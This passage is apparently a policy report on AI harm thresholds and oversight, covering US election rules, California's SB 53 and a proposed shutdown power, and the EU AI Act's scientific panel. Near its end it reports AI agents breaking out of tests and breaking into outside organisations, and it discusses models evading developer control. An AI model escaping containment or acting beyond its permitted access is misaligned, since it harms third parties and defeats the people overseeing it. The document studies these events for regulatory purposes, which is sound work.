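The FCC did not need to estimate how many people had stayed home because of the call, and it didn't. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires consent even for truthful automated calls, because Congress decided in 1991 that people find them a nuisance whatever their content. The FCC had already used the Act to impose a penalty of more than $5 million for a 2020 voter suppression scheme.

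The ruling covers only telephone calls that use an artificial voice, so it doesn't apply to a live caller who tells voters the same lie or to a fake video posted online. The FCC later proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and rules requiring callers to disclose them.

In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to clarify that a law against fraudulent misrepresentation covered deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads. In September 2024 the FEC refused to start writing a rule, and explained its decision in *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024).

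The law bars candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. It also bars anyone from pretending to speak for a candidate or party to raise money. The FEC reasoned that the law already applied to fraud by any means, including AI, and decided to deal with cases one at a time. A companion document, the FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), treats AI-assisted media the same way as forged signatures, but it is only guidance and does not bind the public or the commission.

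The FEC had received more than 2,000 comments. Its notice mentions the commenters' range of views on whether a rule was desirable, but contains no finding on how common political deepfakes were or what harm they did. Doubts about the FEC's authority probably mattered more, and a forecast of the damage from deepfakes could not have expanded that authority. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* reports that most commissioners seemed to believe they had no authority to issue broader AI rules.

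In *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*, Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard welcomed the guidance as clarification at a critical time before the election. Public Citizen's co-president, in *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, accused the commission of avoiding a simple request.

Both commissions concluded that an old law applied to AI, but the FCC's decision had more practical force because Congress had written the two laws differently. An investigator can establish that a voice was artificial and that the person called had not consented. Under the election law, the investigator has to show that someone fraudulently claimed to act for another candidate. An ad that openly comes from a candidate's opponents may not meet that test, even if it shows him saying things he never said.

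Neither commission cited CISA's note or any other expert forecast. The warnings may have made officials more willing to act, but the commissions based their written reasons on the wording of the laws and, in the FCC's case, on incidents that had already happened.

Stockwell raised a similar problem in Britain, writing in his evidence to Parliament that it was still unclear whether Ofcom and the Electoral Commission had the powers and resources to deal with serious AI threats. Online campaign material in the UK must be labelled as campaign material, but campaigns do not have to disclose that they edited it with AI. He proposed requiring each edited ad to include a record of who had changed it and how.

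### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI far more openly in the American midterm elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 AI-generated ads that accounted for more than $187 million in spending, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The true total may be higher. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in its explainer *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that in October the project called its count of 220 ads "almost certainly" too low because AI use is hard to detect.

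Strategists and voters interviewed for KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought many of the ads were too absurd or obviously fake to persuade people. More than 90% of the money behind the ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", but he won. One Republican strategist expected viewers to be unable to tell the difference by 2028. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, but some don't require a disclaimer.

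Foreign operations seem to have had little success either. US intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others, but CNA reports that these appeared minimal. It also reports no sign that anyone hacked voting systems or altered counts. The research firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

An Iranian operation got further. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the operation.

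Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center also tested popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated it themselves. This matters more as voters turn to chatbots for information. In a survey by political consultants, cited by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot.

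CISA had lost much of its capacity to advise election officials. Since January 2025, the Trump administration had laid off or pushed out more than 1,000 CISA employees, about a third of the agency. An election technology expert who had consulted for CISA called the agency "literally nonexistent" in election preparations from 2025 until mid-September 2026, according to the ProPublica investigation in Salon's *Trump appointees asked federal cybersecurity agency to secretly acquire a voting machine* (2026).

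On 24 September CISA offered states an election security plan, which Maine's secretary of state called "too little, too late" (Yeni Şafak, *DHS pushed secret voting machine hack test after Trump return*). Arizona still planned to accept federal help on election day (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*).

In 2024 CISA set up a war room to share intelligence with states and briefed reporters every few hours on election day. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency would be largely absent for the midterms. The agency also cancelled its election-day press briefing. A spokesperson said CISA had the specialists and tools to respond to attacks and was stronger than ever, according to Excélsior's *Agencia de seguridad electoral de EU no ofrecerá ruedas de prensa hoy*.

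CISA may take longer to regain trust than to replace the staff it lost. Salon reports that political appointees asked CISA in 2025 to secretly obtain a voting machine, hack it and pass any flaws to the White House without telling the manufacturer. Staff told them it was impossible, and the appointees eventually gave up. The administration later declassified records about the 2020 election that included sensitive material from states, and some state officials stopped sharing information with the agency. Any future CISA panel on election risks would therefore have less evidence.

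The quiet midterms are some evidence against the idea that federal defences prevented serious AI interference in 2024. If they had, we would expect more visible trouble in the midterms, when those defences were much weaker and AI use was far higher. But states had other defences, including what they had learned from working with CISA since 2018, and OpenAI stopped at least one operation. The Democrats also won by a landslide, which made the midterms an easier test than a close election would be, because losing a few hundred votes in a district would rarely have changed the winner.

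### Whether a harm threshold can cover elections

SB 53 leaves disinformation out of its definition of catastrophic risk, although EU rules for the most capable models cover harmful manipulation. Nobody appears to have proposed a threshold for electoral harm equivalent to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Delphi study of 24 AI risks ranked political harms, but described them in phrases such as "systematic voter suppression" instead of quantities.

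A legislature could count how many people saw a piece of false content. Platforms have this information, and Stockwell wants the law to make them share data on harmful campaigns with trusted researchers. But exposure is a poor measure of harm, since people may see a fake and laugh at it. Spending is a poor measure too, and the $187 million in 2026 is an example.

Lost votes are closer to the harm itself, but a fixed threshold for them would give odd results. Suppose one attack stops 4,000 people from voting in a race with a margin of 60,000, and another stops 40 people in a race with a margin of 25. A threshold of 1,000 lost votes would cover only the first attack, which could not have changed the winner. A threshold that compared lost votes with the margin would cover only the second. That attack would have changed the winner only if at least 33 of the 40 had meant to vote for the loser,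 and an investigator cannot check how people would have voted.

Surveys can measure trust in elections, but trust tends to fall among supporters of the losing side and may also fall in response to warnings about AI. It would therefore be very hard to show that a particular model had caused a drop of, say, five percentage points.

The two commissions avoided these problems by regulating conduct. The FEC interprets "damaging" to mean that someone intended to suppress votes for the candidate or party they impersonated, so an investigator doesn't have to show that any voter stayed home. This works for campaigns and callers, whose intentions an investigator can examine, but less well for a frontier model developer, which usually has no such intention and needs to know what scale of misuse it must guard against.

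The most workable measure for developers is probably physical disruption, such as the number of voters turned away because an attacker deleted registration records or shut down polling stations. Officials could count these voters, and a panel could estimate the chance of such an attack step by step, as the cyber experts did. If a legislature set the threshold at 10,000 people turned away, the definition would cover a large attack on voter rolls but not a forged video that misled a million people who then voted.

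## California: how the number of deaths in the catastrophic risk definition was set

SB 53 counts only harm to people and property, which avoids the problem of measuring electoral harm. Senator Scott Wiener proposed it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047. The July 2025 draft covered harm to more than 100 people, and the number had been lowered to 50 by the time Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. No expert estimate appears to have supported either figure.

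### The definition in full

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. People often summarise this threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which leaves out serious injuries. On the natural reading, an attack that kills two people and seriously injures 49 meets the threshold. The law doesn't define serious injury. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share value does not count.

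The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

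The definition excludes information that is available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to that harm.

Because the definition contains no risk threshold, each company decides, at least at first, which risks are "material". Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to publish a framework that describes how they decide when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and have to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, for instance if a company fails to follow its own framework. The law does not forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, so the figure of 50 mainly determines which dangers companies have to assess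 and write about.

For some scenarios, the definition's list of routes to harm matters more than the number of deaths. A fatal AI error in a power company's control system probably fits none of the routes, because murder and assault normally require some form of intent, and a model that makes a mistake has not evaded anyone's control. So lowering the number from 50 to 10 would not bring such an accident into the definition.

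### SB 1047 and the 2025 working group

SB 1047 would have gone much further. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down completely, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and created a state board to oversee the rules.

In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He also mentioned that state agencies were already analysing how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure.

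He then set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group asked more than 60 experts for feedback and published a 53-page report in June 2025, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. The report recommended more openness about companies' safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections.

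The report influenced the routes in SB 53. Wiener quoted its warning about growing evidence for "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", and all three concerns appear in the definition. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of the bill, also titled *SB 53* (2025), was written for a hearing on 11 September. It cites the group's advice to concentrate on marginal risk, which is the risk AI models add to the risk from older technology such as search engines. The committee's staff argued that each route in the bill involves something that used to require expert knowledge.

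Marginal risk does not determine how many deaths the definition should require, though. A model that helps an amateur make a nerve agent adds risk whether an attack would be likely to kill 30 people or 300. The committee's account of what it took from the working group covers the kind of risk but not its size.

Legislators did not follow all of the group's advice. The report cautioned against using a company's general features to decide whether the law covers it, since a small developer can build a powerful model, as China's DeepSeek did. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Business groups that wanted further amendments quoted the report's warning to the Legislature.

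### From 100 people to 50

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the 8 July text, gives the figure as 100. It had fallen to 50 by the 2 September text, according to an analysis for the full Assembly, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists amended texts on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, so the change was made in the text of 17 July or that of 2 September.

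Neither the July summary of the committee's planned amendments nor the September lists of later changes mention the change to the number of victims. The 2 September analysis gives the new figure but no reason for it. The last floor analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 amendments, including the removal of contractors from the whistleblower rules, but none of them concerns the number of victims.

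Lowering the number of deaths to 50 also made the bill broader, although staff explained that legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". Legislators may have accepted 50 in return for tighter wording elsewhere, but the analyses contain no evidence of this.

| Part of the definition | Text of 8 July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
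| Damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, not counting lost share value |
| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Weapons | Expert-level help | Expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts the attack or assists in it | The model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight |
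| Loss of control | The model evades its developer or user | The model evades its developer or user |
| Publicly available information | Not excluded | Excluded |

Some of the less visible changes probably matter more than the number. Suppose criminals use an AI model to write malware and then direct an attack that destroys $1.5 billion in property. The July draft would have covered this because the model assisted, but the final law doesn't, because humans directed the attack. The nine attacks that SaferAI's researchers modelled are of this kind, so most of that work describes risks that had been dropped from the definition by September.

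The change from "scheme or course of conduct" to "a single incident" has a similar effect on fraud. If a model working alone stole $20,000 from each of 60,000 people over six months, the thefts would total $1.2 billion and would clearly be one scheme, but a court might well treat them as 60,000 separate incidents.

Experts could have estimated for legislators how many more events would qualify if the number of victims in the definition were halved. For large disasters, the number of events that harm more than *N* people often falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *a* is a constant estimated from past events. Halving *N* then multiplies the number of qualifying events by 2<sup>*a*</sup>. If *a* is 1, twice as many events qualify, and if *a* is 0.5, about 1.4 times as many do. A panel could have estimated *a* separately for each route to catastrophe. The estimate would hardly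 matter for an engineered epidemic, which would pass both limits if it spread at all, but it would matter for a chemical attack on a railway station, where the number of victims could fall between the two limits.

If the two limits are meant to mark equally serious events, the amendment also doubled the amount of damage treated as equivalent to one victim, from $10 million in the July draft to $20 million in the final law. The Legislature was entitled to make this value judgement without consulting anyone, but no one wrote down a reason for it, which makes it harder to defend or criticise.

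According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee took the bill back for a last hearing because of extensive amendments on the Assembly floor, and its chair allowed two witnesses on each side to speak for two minutes each. Staff noted that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions, because the new text had appeared only late the week before.

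### Who can change the definition

The July draft would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. He could not have extended the definition to companies with fewer resources or well behind the frontier, even if he thought they had become dangerous, without asking the Legislature for a new law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* said the power would help the law keep up with the technology, but would also give the Attorney General "a ton of power" over developers. It also contrasted the draft, which relied on computing power, with New York's similar RAISE Act, which at the time also had a threshold of at least $100 million spent on training a model.

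Legislators removed the Attorney General's power in September. The committee's analysis lists this among the concessions to opponents but doesn't record a specific argument against the power. Instead, the law requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The department must consider recent evidence, similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It should also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company work out before it starts training whether the law will apply.

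"Catastrophic risk" is not among the definitions the department must review. If new laboratory trials showed that models made small chemical attacks much easier, the department could recommend covering more developers, but the law does not require it to reconsider the 50 people, the $1 billion or the three routes. The Attorney General's proposed power did not extend to them either. The Legislature can change them at any time, but nobody is required to advise it to do so.

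The department can recommend changes to the definitions it does review, but it cannot make those changes itself. A bill that follows its first report would usually take effect no earlier than January 2028, unless legislators treated it as urgent. The working group had advised the state to make sure it could update its thresholds, and even replace the measures behind them, because the technology changes quickly. The yearly reports meet this advice only if legislators act on them.

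The first report is due on 1 January 2027. As of early August 2026, California's register of agency reports listed none as filed (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

### The law's numbers on the Delphi scale

SB 53's threshold for harm is lower than the "catastrophic" level in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, by an amount that depends on the kind of harm. The study's "catastrophic" percentages therefore do not give the likelihood of harm as the law defines it.

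| Event | Level on the Delphi scale |
|---|---|
| 51 people seriously injured, nobody killed | Minor |
| 51 people killed | Substantial |
| 101 people killed, the lowest toll under the July draft | Severe |
| Slightly more than $1 billion in losses | Severe |
| More than a million deaths, or losses of at least $100 billion | Catastrophic |

The study's minimum for a catastrophe is about 20,000 times the law's number of victims and 100 times its dollar amount. The Legislature lowered the law's death threshold from 100 to 50, which moved the lowest qualifying death toll down one level, from "severe" to "substantial".

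Adding up the percentages that the panel gave to the top three levels would not help, because "Substantial" begins with a single casualty and the total would include events far too small to meet the law's definition. The study's probabilities are not a safe lower limit either, because they are not restricted to single incidents.

The Legislature could ask a panel of experts how likely it is that, by the end of 2030, a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the three listed things will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It could then ask the same question about more than 100 people. The difference between the two estimates would show how much the 2025 amendment mattered.

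### The 2026 panel and the emergency shutdown

Newsom turned to experts again in September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside computer systems and employees of AI companies had publicly warned of catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that he ordered the formation of a panel on 18 September. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the panel had until 16 November to recommend changes to the law.

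The panel had four members: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive and the first White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. They know a great deal about governing technology, but their short biographies in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) don't mention any work on pathogens, power grids or cyberattacks. The panel was therefore better suited to designing institutions than to estimating how likely a given attack is.

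Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing while companies train, release and run their models. Officials could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. They could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters, a California politics news organisation, reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

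Several of the proposals would restore or extend what legislators had taken out of SB 53 a year earlier. The July 2025 draft required independent audits from 2030 and protected contractors who reported dangers, but legislators dropped both provisions. They also narrowed the list of incidents that companies must report, so losing control of a model generally counts only if someone dies or is hurt. A developer may therefore not have to report an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's network, unless the agent also deceived the developer in a way that showed a much higher catastrophic risk. The panel wants companies to report more kinds of incident, and to report the critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

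To make auditors more independent, the panel also proposed that the state license them and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they keep getting work.

None of the published proposals would change the definition's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. But if officials could order an emergency shutdown, it would matter much more that the definition doesn't specify a probability. Suppose officials learn that a model is moving through hospital networks and its developer will not stop it. Nobody has been hurt yet, and they put the chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries at 5%. Under SB 53 that outcome would be catastrophic, but the law doesn't specify whether a 5% chance is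 enough to act on. Shutting down the model could also injure people if other hospitals depend on it. A legislature that creates this power would need to set a risk threshold, or at least say how officials should weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of acting.

Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said he would work quickly with the Legislature to put full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

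### The harms it leaves out

SB 53's definition omits disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm. CalMatters similarly criticised the 2026 panel's report for covering only catastrophic risk and not automated discrimination, job losses or children's safety. The Delphi panel's ranking partly supports these criticisms. SB 53 directly addresses two of the five risks that the panel ranked most severe (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks). It does not address the other three, which are false information, the concentration of power and the race between developers.

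A narrow definition is easier to enforce. Investigators can count people in hospital and add up repair bills, but they have no agreed way to measure how much a false story damaged an election. A company can also plan for three listed routes to harm more easily than for any harm its model might contribute to. Even so, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called an earlier version of the definition vague and said it lacked objective thresholds. Adding social harms would have made that complaint harder to answer.

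There is a further reason to legislate separately on discrimination. In *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), written for a hearing that May, the same committee's staff described hospital software that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. Such harm can affect thousands of people without any single incident. It often comes from small predictive programs far below the law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so adding discrimination to SB 53 would have missed many of the worst cases. The staff called these risks concrete and common, and the risks of frontier models speculative for now but possibly catastrophic.

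California has other laws on deepfakes, privacy, fraud and workers, and in September 2026 Newsom signed bills to protect people who live near data centres. The panel's members also argue that once the state has accredited auditors to test for catastrophic risk, it will be easier to have models tested for other harms. That is plausible for disinformation, since an auditor can check how readily a model produces it, but less plausible for environmental damage, which depends on how much electricity and water data centres use rather than on how a model behaves in a test.

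Enforcing SB 53 as it stands also depends on countable harms less than it may seem, because the law mostly requires companies to publish documents. The Attorney General can establish that a company failed to publish one without counting victims. The Legislature could have required large developers to explain how they assess the risk of mass disinformation without setting a threshold for the damage. Countable harms are much more useful when a law lets officials shut a model down, because a company that challenges the order will want to know exactly which harm the officials were trying to prevent.

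## The European Union: a scientific panel that can issue formal alerts

The EU's AI Act describes the harm in words, without numerical thresholds like California's 50 people and $1 billion, and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code. A panel of 60 experts can send the regulator, the AI Office, a formal warning about a particular model. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

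### A definition without a number

Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses and products that depend on the model.

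None of these conditions sets a threshold in deaths or money, so the regulator has to decide what is "significant". The wording covers some harms that SB 53 leaves out. An operation that misled millions of voters, for example, could count as harm to society as a whole. The wording may miss other harms, such as a regional blackout caused by an AI system misreading a sensor. If a much weaker model would have made the same mistake, the risk is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities.

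Most of the numbers the Act uses measure the model. The law presumes that a model above its compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on features such as its parameters, training data and registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Act's definition of a "serious incident", which companies must report, is more concrete, and a single death is enough to qualify, but it applies only after the harm has happened.

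### How the Code of Practice narrowed the definition

Companies needed something more specific to plan for, so the EU published a Code of Practice for them on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it through a broad consultation, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Thirteen of them led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs, and more than 1,000 participants contributed, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, credits much of the Code's adoption to the vice-chairs, who had practical expertise and spent many hours on the work.

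The Code's safety chapter names four systemic risks that every company signing it must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The list is a minimum, because companies must also look for other systemic risks. The Act itself covers more than the list. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), for instance, includes threats to basic rights among the large-scale harms that companies must address.

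The four risks have no harm thresholds either. Each company defines risk levels for its models, mainly by what the models can do, and explains which levels it considers acceptable. The drafters collected comments on successive texts, which is different from expert elicitation. Their choice of risks may well be right, but critics cannot check it against a probability because the drafters published no estimate of how likely any of the four was.

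Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies can show compliance with the Act in other ways. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Meta did not, but it still has to obey the Act.

### Who sits on the panel

The Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026 for a renewable two-year term. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities, and warns of systemic risks. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

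*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. Members serve as individuals. During their term they may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Members may have worked for a provider in the past, and two of them, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work for OpenAI. Zenner thought it was acceptable for some members to have industry ties, since many of the best researchers do, as long as enough members had none.

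Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, objected much more strongly to the national quotas. The Commission must appoint one to three people from each EU country, and from each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable candidates apply and the panel can still cover the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. Zenner wrote that national governments had pressured the Commission into this. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have someone ready to deal with frontier AI, and wanted the Commission to choose specialists in testing advanced models rather than generalists.

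The European Commission's published membership list includes at least one person from each of the 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland. Together, these countries have 49 of the 60 seats, one more than the minimum. The other 11 members come from elsewhere, including two each from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The list doesn't show whether the quotas kept out better candidates, but Zenner got some of what he wanted, since the members include Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who co-founded organisations that test advanced models.

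Several members helped write the material they now have to apply. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung were among the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter. Anderljung also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues, and Mario Fritz co-wrote the study of language models as stand-in experts. These members know the subject unusually well, but they may be slow to notice a danger missing from their own list of four risks.

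Security specialists are better represented on the panel than people who run infrastructure or elections. The Commission's list of the panel's fields includes misuse, cyberattacks and the security of AI companies, but not power grids, water systems or elections. Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu work on biosecurity, and Vincent Lenders has led cyber-defence research for the Swiss government. Walter Quattrociocchi's research on online misinformation is relevant to elections but doesn't involve running them. Intelligence agencies have no seats, so the panel may know little about which groups are planning attacks.

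Some of the knowledge the panel lacks is available elsewhere. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a permanent role in a separate Advisory Forum, and Agence Europe reports that the agency also supports the Commission directly. But the Forum cannot issue an alert. The panel can hold hearings, where a grid engineer could explain how long a blackout might last. The Secretariat, which the Commission provides, must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so hearings are a poor way to gather secret intelligence.

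### Two grounds for an alert

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the scientific panel issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

A classification alert is about a model's abilities or reach. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, half the threshold for the legal presumption, and it performs as well as the best models. The panel could support an alert with test scores, without describing any attack. If the Commission then designates the model, its developer has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

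An alert about a concrete risk is useful even when the law already classifies the model. Suppose testers find that a well-known model can take over the software that several European hospitals share. Its developer already has the extra duties that come with classification, so classifying the model again would achieve nothing. The panel would have to describe how the model could cause harm in the EU, and it would need experts on hospitals as well as experts on AI.

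"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, but "concrete identifiable" excludes many longer-term scenarios. For example, the median specialist's forecast of a 1.5% chance of an epidemic was about a level of AI ability, not a particular model. The forecast could support an alert only alongside evidence that a named model had reached that level and that attackers could use the model.

### From a suspicion to a legal measure

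The procedure has six steps.

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They can do this at any time without the AI Office's permission. The Commission pays members only for work that the AI Office has requested, so they would apparently do this unpaid.
2. They gather evidence. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, can ask for a company's documents if a third of the panel (20 of 60) agrees. The AI Office can refuse, but has to give reasons. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and two colleagues can read the documents.
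3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60. Unless the panel's own rules treat silence as consent, failing to reply has the same effect as voting no.
4. The panel sends the alert with its reasons. It must give the company's contact point, the relevant facts, why the panel is issuing the alert, and any other information it considers relevant.
5. The AI Office evaluates the alert within two weeks and either launches a measure or closes the alert. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it, so the process can take much longer.
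6. Before acting, the AI Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model, or require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Three panel members advise it on the measures.

The AI Office has to answer an alert, but it doesn't have to act on it. The regulation does not explicitly require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, though EU case law on departing from scientific advice may. The regulation also doesn't require an alert to estimate probability or damage, and it doesn't require a record of dissenting panel members' views.

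The restriction on documents protects trade secrets but has a considerable drawback. Up to 57 members may have to vote on a model without seeing the company's own test results, relying instead on three colleagues' summaries. Under the IDEA protocol, by contrast, experts would normally discuss the same evidence before giving a second estimate.

A majority vote also acts much like taking the median of the members' forecasts. Suppose 29 members put the chance of serious harm at 60%, the other 31 put it at 5%, and everyone thinks 10% is enough for an alert. The alert fails by 29 votes to 31, although the panel's average estimate is about 32%. Some of the 31 might change their votes if they saw how worried their colleagues were. They would be more likely to see this if the panel collected anonymous estimates before voting, which the regulation allows but does not require.

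An alert needs only a reason to suspect a systemic risk, not proof that the model is dangerous. The Commission can require the company to reduce the risk if the AI Office evaluates the model and the results raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which is a higher standard. An alert is therefore most useful when it identifies what the AI Office should test. In the hospital example, this might be whether the model can still take over the software after the developer has added its safeguards.

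### What the panel had done by December 2026

The panel appears to have issued no alert or formal opinion by early December 2026. The regulation lists opinions and recommendations among the documents to be published, but not alerts, so the panel could have issued an alert that was not made public.

The AI Office can act without an alert. It received new powers on 2 August and, according to Mondaq, used them on 29 August to send its first formal requests for information. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the requests to these companies also covered safety, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

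The safety questions followed two incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. Reuters reported that both companies briefed the Commission before the incidents became public. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews article, says the AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests therefore drew on company disclosures and known incidents, and apparently not on any estimate of future harm.

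Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the panel's advice lay behind the requests, but the Commission's account supports this only for later ones. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control, and members then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office sent further questions on 6 November, asking about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

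According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the AI Office needed to ask again because the Commission still had no overall picture. The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious problem for a panel that relies on company records, because developers cannot provide evidence they did not collect.

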